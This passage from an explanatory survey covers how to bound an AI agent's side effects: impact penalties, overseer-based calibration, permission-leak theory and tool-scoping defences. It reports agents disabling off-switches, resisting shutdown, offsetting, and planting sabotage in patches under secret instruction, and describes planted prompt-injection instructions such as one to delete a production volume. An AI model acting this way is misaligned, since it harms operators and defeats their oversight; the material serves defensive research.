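and the agent maximizes R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a)/scale(s).

For *test-1*, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each day the volume is connected, the other gives 1 for each day it is deleted, and γ is 0.9. If the agent does nothing today, the two goals are worth 10 and 8.1. If it disconnects the volume, they are worth 9.1 and 8.1. If it deletes the volume, they are worth 1 and 9. The penalties are therefore 0.9 for disconnecting and 9.9 for deleting. Dividing by the scale of 18.1 gives 0.05 and 0.55.

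The deletion's penalty includes 0.9 for making the second goal easier. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because an agent might stop its operators from switching it off. The agent would then keep abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize this.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble the real one. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. But the test worlds were tiny, and almost any goal in them depends on the few objects present.

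### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one of the 2018 gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. If the diner ate the sushi, the world would move further from its starting state, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt. The tidying agent could lower its penalty by reversing every edit its colleagues make during the day.

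The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. Now suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Agents in the experiment collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

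The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the agent's current state. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline includes an intact vase. In five gridworlds, Turner and colleagues' agent passed every test with this baseline but failed at least one with each of the other two baselines.

The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines work badly when doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. The 2018 paper notes that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues argued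 in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default, since the agent isn't responsible for those outcomes. That is reasonable for the diner's sushi, but an agent that is already driving is responsible for a crash caused by its inaction.

### Rolling the world forward

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline.

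Penalties based on reachability and attainable utility include some foresight, because both assume that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards. They therefore count a loss as soon as no later action can prevent it, as in an irrecoverable state, but not while the agent could still prevent it, even if it won't.

The release program reads the volume *test-2* every Friday, and production fails if it can't. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns 1 for each day that production runs, γ is 0.9, and production stays down once it has failed. If the agent deletes *test-2* on Monday, production can run only on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The goal's value on Tuesday is then 2.71 instead of 10, so the penalty is 7.29. If the agent only disconnects *test-2*, it can still reconnect the volume through Thursday. Tuesday's value is still 10, so the penalty is zero, even if the agent then forgets about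 the volume and production fails on Friday.

The measure needs an *inaction rollout* to catch such effects. The world model runs two simulations, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and one in which it does nothing from the start, and compares the results. For the disconnected volume, a three-step rollout ends on Thursday, when the agent could still reconnect it, and gives a penalty of zero, while a four-step rollout ends on Friday and gives a penalty of 10. The rollout length is a prediction horizon, and it has to cover the same four days as the plain forecast.

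Turner and colleagues compared rollouts at the ninth step, using a perfect model. In one of their worlds, the agent could disable its off-switch only within the first two steps. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling it was only 1, because an agent that did nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second. Comparing with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their discount factor of 0.996. The agent without rollouts disabled the switch, and the agent with rollouts left it alone. The rollout's length made no difference as long as it covered the relevant events.

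A comparison at a single step misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 method instead compares the rollouts at every future step, and gives the comparison k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, disconnecting *test-2* has a penalty of 7.29. The method has no fixed cut-off, but later effects count for less. For a failure 20 days after the action, the penalty is only 14% of the full loss with γ = 0.9, and 83% with γ = 0.99. A γ closer to 1 also makes the values harder to learn. In one of Turner and colleagues' worlds, performance was best at 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1, because the agent needed more data.

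Rollouts can also remove the agent's reason to repair what it has done. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Attainable utility preservation makes this worse because it also penalizes gains. If the tidying agent disconnects *test-2* on Monday, it receives a penalty of 10, and if it reconnects the volume on Tuesday, it receives another 10 for saving production.

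Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to the inaction baseline, under which the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door. To stop the agent from undoing its task, they suggested rewarding it in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no such state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off.

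### Jumping without landing

An inaction rollout simulates the agent taking one action and then stopping. Lindner and colleagues object that this is inaccurate for any plan that needs a later step. An agent that jumps can plan its landing, but the rollout leaves out the actions it would take to land, so the measure penalizes the jump as if the agent were going to crash.

Suppose the tidying agent wants to replace *test-2* with an identical copy on a newer disk. It disconnects the old volume on Monday and connects the copy on Tuesday, before the release. The plan is harmless, but the rollout of Monday's action doesn't include Tuesday's, so production fails on Friday in the rollout and the agent receives the full penalty of 10.

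Lindner and colleagues propose simulating a different policy after the action, such as the one the agent is currently following. The rollout then includes connecting the copy, and the penalty falls to zero. This should also help with the door, since an agent that closes doors behind it would receive no penalty for opening one. They suggest this as a research direction but did not test it.

The proposal requires the agent to predict its own behaviour as well as the world's. If it wrongly expects to connect the copy on Tuesday, the measure approves a plan that takes production down. The inaction rollout also correctly predicts what happens if someone stops the agent on Monday evening. Interrupting a plan can be dangerous even when completing it is safe, as with the half-finished data migration. An engineer could run both rollouts and refer the plan to a person if the results differ. This would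 fit another of Lindner and colleagues' suggestions, to treat a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback.

### Scores from overseers instead of forecasts

With all these methods, the designer has to choose the weight of the penalty, usually by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction could turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm. Computing what remains achievable is also impractical for an LLM agent on a company's servers. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents in evaluations.

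Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address both problems with a method they call *calibrated collective oversight*. It keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the value functions with scores from several overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, or any program that gives an action a number. If q_i(s, a) is overseer i's score and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

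Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|.

The system takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own rating. It then observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adjusts λ:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α).

Here α is the average loss that the designer will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action in twenty therefore leaves λ unchanged. If harm is more frequent, λ rises until the system falls back on the baseline action, which the theory assumes never causes a loss. If λ̄ is a level at which the system always does so, the average loss after T actions is at most

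α + [(λ̄ − λ(0))/η + 1]/T.

With λ̄ = 3, λ(0) = 0 and η = 0.3, the average can exceed the target by at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software repairs from SWE-bench Lite. For each repair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, using up to 4, 8 or 12 turns. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told the model to plant a vulnerability in the longest patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project. The agent's rating was proportional to the number of turns, and the shortest patch was the baseline.

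| Setting | Sabotaged patches accepted | Repairs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always the shortest patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the longest patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept sabotage close to or below the target, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. A system with no overseers could choose the longest patch in a random 9% of cases and the shortest otherwise. About 5% of the patches it accepted would also be sabotaged, and about 13.5% of its repairs would pass. The overseers' advantage at that target is 0.8 percentage points, or two or three repairs out of 300. Most of the effect comes from the rule for λ, which sets how often the system can take the risk while keeping sabotage near the target.

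The method works well when conditions change. In a separate test, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. With a 5% target, the method accepted 6.1% sabotaged patches during the dangerous period, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold accepted 18.2%.

The second main experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that tests whether agents behave ethically while pursuing rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of Haiku 4.5 each monitored it for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, violations fell from 21.5% without oversight to 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% with targets of 5%, 10% and 15%. With the 15% target, the agent earned as much reward as it did without oversight. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced violations from 30% to 12%, but the reward fell from 435 to 343.

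The designers still had to specify what counted as harm in these games. The baseline was whichever action had the fewest violations in a list of 13 categories, and the loss counted any violations beyond that minimum. The method also needs feedback on each loss. The researchers knew immediately which patches contained a vulnerability because they had ordered it, whereas a company might find out months later. If losses are discovered up to D actions late, the bound grows by D/T. Over 300 actions, a delay of 200 raises the bound by 67 percentage points, which makes it useless. The method doesn't require a forecast of delayed harm, but it can't learn from the harm until it happens.

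### A low average can include a disaster

A limit on the average loss is useful if the losses are small and frequent, but it gives little protection against a single loss that the company can't survive. For example, if the tidying agent deletes *live* once in 200 working days, and that counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.5%, which is within a target of 1%.

A stricter target doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company sets α to one in 20,000, the error rate that the first section calculated for this permission. Multiplying the bound by T gives the total loss it allows:

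αT + (λ̄ − λ(0))/η + 1.

Over 200 days, αT is 0.01. If λ starts at λ̄, the total is 1.01, so the bound still allows the agent to delete *live* once. The bound rules this out only if λ starts far enough above λ̄ to stay there for all 200 days, and then the system takes the baseline action every day and the agent never deletes anything.

The update rule also raises λ only after a loss. As long as nothing goes wrong, λ falls a little at every step, so a long safe period makes the system less cautious. This is sensible for patches, because a system that never accepts a bad one is probably rejecting good ones too. But for *live*, λ can rise only after the loss the company wanted to prevent. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring for them.

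### What the world model still has to include

With an impact measure, the designer doesn't have to list harms, but the penalty is only as accurate as the model that predicts the effects. Suppose the tidying agent's model wrongly predicts that the agent could restore *test-1* from a backup in one step. The relative reachability penalty for deleting *test-1* then falls from 0.633 to 0.063. At PocketOS, the backups were on the deleted volume, and a model that wrongly predicted an easy restore from them would have made the deletion look almost harmless.

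The penalty also depends on how much of the world the model includes. If the model records only whether each of the four volumes exists, there are 16 states. Without discounting, deleting any volume makes half of them unreachable, so deleting *live* has the same penalty as deleting *test-1*. If the model also includes ten customers, each with or without a booking, and bookings exist only while *live* does, there are 8,200 states. Deleting *live* then makes 99.9% of them unreachable, while deleting *test-1* still makes only half unreachable. The penalty reflects the loss of bookings only if someone includes them in the model, though nobody has to specify that losing them is bad.

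Even a complete model doesn't show which changes matter. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose agent is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. They also point out that better prediction can make an impact measure less useful. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes the weather, so an agent that could predict this would be heavily penalized for almost any action and might do nothing. Naiff and Goel worry that an agent that calculates its own penalty could underestimate it, because the agent has a reason to adopt a model in which its actions appear harmless.

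An agent could avoid a penalty on gaining abilities by creating another agent, or persuading a person, to act for it. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself can achieve, so it may not count an independent helper's new abilities.

Exact calculations soon become impractical even in toy worlds. The 2020 paper tested a measure based on the agent's ability to complete future tasks. In a puzzle with two boxes, the exact version prevented every side effect, but with three boxes it ran out of memory. With three boxes, an approximate version left about one side effect per game, compared with three for an agent without the measure.

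A company can't do this calculation for all its servers, but it may be able to record which programs read which volumes. The tidying agent's model needs that record to give the right penalty for disconnecting *test-2*. The company could also use the record directly to work out what the agent can break with its permissions.

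## How can the reach of a set of permissions be worked out?

A company can use a record of which programs read which volumes to work out part of what its tidying agent could break. To work out the rest, it needs to know what the agent and every other program are allowed to do, and how those permissions combine. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s.

The best-known rule for keeping reach small is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) recommended it mainly because it limits the damage that can result from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer ways for privileged programs to interact, so there are fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege.

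Least privilege is harder to apply to an LLM agent, because nobody knows which permissions the task needs until the user types a request. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of an agent that has to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. On that site, it only needs to open the issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. Christodorescu and colleagues also examined 11 real attacks on agents and found breaches of least privilege in four, and failures to control the flow of information in most.

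### Permission and authority

An agent with few permissions can still have a long reach. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish *permission*, which covers what a program may do directly, from *authority*, which also covers what it can cause through other programs. An agent's reach is its authority in this sense. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but if Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission.

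In *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a mailing-list discussion of the two terms, the computer scientist Alan Karp gives the example of a web page stored in a file that only the administrator and the web server have permission to read. The server shows the file's contents to anyone who visits the site, but someone who looked only at permissions might think the file was a good place for secrets. Karp adds that a program's authority can change while its permissions stay the same. If an engineer updated the release program to copy settings from *test-3* as well as *test-2*, the tidying agent could break production in a new way, even though nobody had granted it any new permissions.

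Miller and Shapiro note that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) treats the distinction as part of a wider problem, which is that programs written separately by different people may interfere destructively when combined.

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a requester who lacks them. Suppose a colleague may not write to *live*, but may ask the backup program, which may write anywhere, to save a copy under any file name. If the colleague names the database file on *live*, the program overwrites the database. In the discussion that Nicol started, Miller describes the confused deputy as one of many bugs that give someone more authority than anyone intended.

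LLM agents are easy to confuse in this way. An outsider can plant instructions in a file, and an agent that reads the file may carry them out with its own permissions. This attack, called prompt injection, is hard to rule out because agents often have to follow instructions they find while working. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even a tool's documentation has to influence the agent's behaviour, or the agent couldn't learn to use the tool.

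Capabilities are one remedy for confused deputies. A *capability* is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants access to it. If the backup program accepted only capabilities, the colleague would have to supply one for the destination, and they have none for *live*.

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command *cp foo.txt bar.txt* gives the copying program two file names, so the program needs permission to open any file the user might name. With *cat < foo.txt > bar.txt*, the system opens both files first and passes them to the program, which needs no other access.

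In one model of a capability system, data can never grant access, so a program can't gain a permission by reading a file. PocketOS's token, by contrast, worked for any program that read it.

### Can a right leak?

Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever get access to a certain file. Checking whether O'Hara has access now isn't enough, because O'Hara might be able to change the list of people with access, or change who may edit that list, and so on.

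Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) made the question precise in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They described a system by an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might access, and a set of rights in each cell. A fixed list of commands can change the table. One command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it, and another might create a new file. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before.

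They proved that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a right can leak. The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape is a program that owns the next one. The symbol in a cell is a right that the program holds over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the program at the position being read. Each command carries out one move of the machine by deleting some of these rights and adding others. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can tell for every machine whether it will.

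So no formula can give, for every system, a number of steps within which a leak will happen if it happens at all. Otherwise, an algorithm could check for leaks by trying every sequence of that length. The spread of permissions therefore has no general equivalent of H*.

Harrison and colleagues cautioned that the result is about all possible systems, and that someone might still prove a particular system safe or find an algorithm for a whole class of systems. They found one for systems in which each command makes a single change to the matrix, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the analysis of this case in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything new, but answering it may take impractically long.

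In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) give an algorithm for checking a well-known scheme in which owners decide who may use their files. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the system's size, so doubling the size makes the check take about eight times as long.

The *take-grant model* allows an even faster check. Jones, Lipton and Snyder published their algorithm in 1976, the same year as the undecidability proof, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, represents a system as a graph. The points are people, programs and files, and an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Rights spread by two rules:

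- If x has the *take* right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- If x has the *grant* right over y, x can give y any right that x has.

Other rules let people and programs create new points and give up rights.

The take rule can model an agent finding a credential. Suppose one of the tidying agent's fifty files contains a token that can delete *live*. In the model, we can give the agent the take right over the file, and the file the right to delete *live*. Applying the rule once then gives the agent that right too.

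To check whether a right can spread from one point to another, Bishop's test searches for suitable paths of take and grant arrows between them. It takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if the programs can create any number of new points. Unlike a step-by-step forecast, the search covers sequences of every length at once. It doesn't have to try different orders, because gaining one right never prevents anyone from gaining another.

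### How three harmless permissions leak a customer list

Information can spread even if rights don't, and Bishop's model has separate rules for it. Suppose the company has a second agent, which writes a weekly report. Three permissions are involved:

- The reporting agent may read the customer list, because the report includes the number of customers.
- The reporting agent may write to a shared folder.
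- An outside contractor's program may read the shared folder, because it turns the reports into charts.

Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the contractor's program receive the customer list, which nobody gave the contractor permission to read. The agent can write to the folder and the program can read it, so the program can receive any information the agent has. The agent can read the customer list, so the program can receive the list too. Bishop calls the rules behind these two steps *post* and *spy*. Removing any one of the three permissions would stop the list from reaching the program this way.

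The same kind of search finds the danger in deleting *test-2*, if we count a deletion as a write. The tidying agent can write to *test-2*, the release program reads *test-2*, and the release program writes to production, so the agent can affect production. The search doesn't require simulating the days between Monday and Friday, but the graph doesn't show when production would fail or how badly.

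*Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) deals with similar paths between whole computers. Data can leak across a network even if an inspector has approved every machine on it.

A company can miss paths if it leaves trusted programs out of the graph. Without the release program, for example, it would miss the path from *test-2* to production. Harrison and colleagues recommended deleting trusted programs before the test, but Li and Tripunitara object that a trusted program can still serve as an intermediary.

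A path search gives an upper bound on reach. Miller and Shapiro explain that a conservative analysis can return a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The reporting agent may only ever write the number of customers, and then the contractor learns no names. Bishop instead assumes that any information that can flow does flow.

An engineer can get a tighter bound by considering how some programs behave. Suppose the reporting agent can no longer write to the folder, but each week submits a whole number from 0 to 1,023 to a small program, which puts the number in the report. The engineer only has to check the small program, because the agent can pass on at most ten bits a week whatever it does. That is 65 bytes a year, enough for a few names but not for the whole list. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formally defines such bounds, some of which depend on how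 programs behave and others only on how they are connected.

### Putting a number on reach

A path search shows what an agent might affect, but not how widely its permissions are spread. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a measure of this spread called *blast radius*, a common security term for how far damage can extend. Parisel argues that least privilege is not enough for agents, because reviewing permissions one at a time can miss what several agents can do together. For example, an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access.

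Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree. The whole company is the root, at depth 0. Its divisions are at depth 1 and their departments at depth 2, and the individual resources are at the ends of the branches. For two different resources, let D be the depth of their *lowest common ancestor*, the smallest branch that contains both. The distance between an action a on one resource and an action b on the other is

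d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D+1),

where F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for the more sensitive resource. Without the multiplier, the distance is 1/2 for resources that meet only at the root, 1/8 for resources that meet one level down, and 1/32 for those that meet two levels down.

An ordinary resource has an F of 1, and a queue for approving access to confidential data has an F of 1.35. Suppose the company's tree divides at the top into test and production, and the queue is in production. The queue and *test-1* meet only at the root, so the distance between them is 1.35 × 1/2 = 0.675. The queue and an ordinary production log meet one level down, so the distance is 1.35 × 1/8, or about 0.169. Each level divides the distance by four, while F can at most double it, so a difference in sensitivity never outweighs a difference in level.

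The next step is an *influence graph*, which shows which agents can affect each other. Two agents *meet* if one can write to a resource the other can read, or if they can exchange messages. If they meet through a resource, Parisel takes the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If they exchange messages, the comparison includes all their actions. The graph has an arrow from the first agent to the second if this distance reaches a threshold the company chooses. For ten agents with sixty actions each, a program has to compare at most 324,000 pairs of actions.

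An agent's *effective autonomy* consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. Parisel's condition for a safe design has three parts. First, no agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions further apart than a set limit. Second, the company must have authorized every arrow. Third, connected agents must not be able to work together to undermine an approval, or combine access to areas the company wants to keep separate.

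In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests software releases and writes the evidence for them, and another reads that evidence and decides on the requests. Each agent's effective autonomy is at most 0.219, below the limit of 0.5, but the design still fails because the first agent can influence the decision on its own request.

The main weakness of the distance is that it measures span, not severity. Parisel acknowledges that reading a resource and deleting it are at distance zero from each other. An agent that can only read and delete *live* therefore has a span of zero, while one that can only read two harmless files in different divisions has a span of 0.5. Another weakness is that the sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, which a company loses when its production system stops.

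The distance also depends on how someone draws the tree. Suppose *live* has the highest multiplier, 2. If the tree divides at the top into test and production, the distance between *test-1* and *live* is 1. If the tree instead puts all the storage volumes in one division, the distance is 0.25. An agent with access to both volumes would exceed a limit of 0.5 with the first tree but stay within it with the second, although its permissions are the same.

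The influence graph can also miss a leak. The reporting agent writes only to the shared folder, and the contractor's program reads only from that folder. The largest distance between the agent's writes and the program's reads is therefore zero, so any threshold above zero leaves no arrow between them. Parisel leaves such local exchanges to ordinary access control, which in this case allowed all three permissions. The limit on the agent's own span would catch the leak only if the customer list and the folder were far enough apart in the tree.

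Parisel tried the method on an invented company and left measuring the precision of the results to future work. Until someone compares the distances with real incidents, they are more useful for choosing which combinations of permissions to inspect than for estimating how much harm an agent could do.

### Does unpredictable behaviour make risk impossible to quantify?

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, argue that nobody can quantify the risk from an LLM agent in advance, because its behaviour is undecidable. They imagine an agent told to simulate a computer program and delete the system's root directory if the program halts. Predicting whether the agent will delete the directory requires knowing whether the program halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

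They conclude that fixed permissions can't govern such agents. An agent with permission to read email might summarize meeting notes or collect password-reset links, depending on what the messages contain.

The proof shows that no test can correctly predict the behaviour of every possible agent, but a company can put an upper bound on the harm without predicting behaviour. If the agent in the example has no permission to delete the root directory, and no way to get that permission or have the directory deleted, the directory is safe from it whether or not the program halts. If the agent does have permission, the company can assume that it will use it. For example, if the tidying agent's reach contains only the three test volumes, and each would cost 500 to replace, the agent can cost the company at most 1,500.

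Shi and colleagues' own proposal depends on a similar estimate. They would allow an action only if the system's trust in the agent, divided by the action's potential destructiveness, reaches a threshold. Someone therefore has to rate how destructive each action could be before the agent takes it. Their proof rules out a general method for predicting whether an agent will take a harmful action, but not an assessment of the damage that the action would do. (A company can also estimate how often an agent takes harmful actions from records of earlier runs, though this doesn't prove what it will do next.)

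Harrison and colleagues' theorem applies to the spread of permissions, so in some systems nobody can calculate an agent's exact reach. The company then has to use a larger set that certainly includes everything the agent can reach, and it may refuse safe permissions as a result.

The bound also holds only if the graph is complete. A graph of the permissions PocketOS meant to give its coding agent would probably have left out the token in an unrelated file, and so would have shown no path to the production volume. Software flaws add paths too. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that in tests of many general-purpose systems, users could always write programs that gained unauthorized access to information.

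Colleagues are particularly hard to include. If the tidying agent can email an administrator who can delete *live*, a worst-case analysis has to assume that the right email could persuade the administrator to do it. The agent's reach then includes everything the administrator can do, and the upper bound is too high to be useful. To lower it, the company has to rely on the administrator to verify such requests, or restrict the email tool so that the agent can't make them.

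## How narrowly can an LLM agent's tools be scoped?

A company that wants to keep its administrator out of the tidying agent's reach can remove the agent's email tool, or keep the tool and limit who the agent can write to. Most such limits apply to *tool calls*, because an LLM agent acts on the outside world through them. A call has a name and arguments, as in *delete_volume(test-1)*, so an ordinary program can check it against a rule.

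### Where to cut access

Suppose a user tells the tidying agent, "Do the clean-up in Priya's email and send her a summary." In the email, Priya asks for *test-1* and *test-3* to be deleted. One of the files the agent reads during the task contains a planted instruction to delete *live*.

The company can hide tools that the task doesn't need. It can also let the agent see a tool but call it only at certain steps, so that deletion has to wait until the user has confirmed the list. A limit on a tool's arguments would let the agent delete *test-1* but not *live*, and email only Priya.

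A tool can also be limited in how much data it returns. To find Priya's request, the agent needs one message, not the whole mailbox. But a limit on each call doesn't cap the total, since an agent that may read twenty messages per call can read two thousand in a hundred calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and lists how to limit this accumulation among the main unsolved problems.

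The agent may also delegate part of the job to a sub-agent, which is another agent that it starts and instructs. Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the user through the company, the main agent and the sub-agent to the tool. In a well-designed system, each handover can only narrow that authority, so a sub-agent that looks up volume sizes should not inherit the right to delete volumes. Checking the sub-agent's calls against its instructions isn't enough, because the main agent wrote those instructions and may have gone beyond what the user asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that, for this reason, is checked both when it delegates work and when the results come back.

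### One clean-up under four systems

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy language to restrict an agent's tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, and a program blocks any call that no rule allows. People can write the rules, or a language model can draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more.

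For the clean-up, the first policy would allow the agent only to find and read Priya's email. After the agent has read it, the language model proposes also letting the agent delete *test-1* and *test-3* and email Priya. A solver then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. If it does, the change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically. If the planted text leads the language model to propose deleting *live*, the solver flags that as an expansion too, and the approver can refuse it.

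Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to redirect agents doing banking, travel and office tasks. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it. To imitate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically in these tests, so the solver's check contributed nothing to the results. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which reduced the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% even when it stayed fixed. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as text that leads an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

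*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes the whole policy before the agent starts. The model sees the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as file names, email addresses and the date, but not the contents of emails or files. This prevents the planted text from influencing the policy, but it also keeps the model from using Priya's list. For the clean-up, the model would have to guess which volumes the agent may delete, perhaps allowing any whose name starts with "test-". That would protect *live* but let the agent delete *test-2*, which nobody asked it to delete. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

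In a test on 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes. In another test, a planted email asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A single planted email is weak evidence about attacks in general. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent could anticipate Conseca's policy and split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless.

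In a third approach, a small classifier reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained the classifier on 500 example tasks from an invented company. The recommended version requires a confidence of at least 0.8 to grant the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for medium-risk ones and 0.4 for the safest. The agent's department must also hold the permission.

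The clean-up request never mentions deletion. If the classifier were only 70% confident that "clean-up" involves deleting storage, it would withhold that permission and the agent couldn't do the job. If it granted the permission, the agent could delete *live* as well, unless someone had defined separate permissions for test and production. Noyan concludes that the coarse list of permissions now limits the method more than the classifier does. Reading a database, for example, is a single permission however sensitive the data is.

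On 100 further tasks, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of all access, weighted by risk. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. This percentage can mislead, because a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Of the 31 risk points in the full set of permissions, the classifier granted an average of 4.9 per task, of which about 0.5 were unnecessary. But 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system must keep that share below 10% and have a precision of at least 90%, and no version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

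Noyan also tested rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. With the classifier switched off, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of three departments' access and blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. Noyan therefore recommends applying these rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, not when the task starts.

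*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method that shows an agent only the tools it needs for its next step. Someone first describes what each tool requires and produces, how risky it is, and which facts must be true before the agent may see it. A program then searches for a sequence of tools that leads to the goal. In the clean-up, the agent would first see only the tool for reading email. The deletion tool would appear after the user had confirmed the list, and the tool for sending email last.

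The search minimizes the number of steps plus λ times their total risk, where a low-risk step counts as 0, a medium-risk step as 1 and a high-risk step as 4. If a task can take either one high-risk step or three low-risk ones, the totals are 1 + 4λ and 3, so the program picks the safer route when λ is above 0.5. If λ is too low, the agent can get stuck, though the program still hides unauthorized tools whatever λ is. At λ = 0.5, the agent failed half the tasks that required authorization, and at λ = 2 it completed them all.

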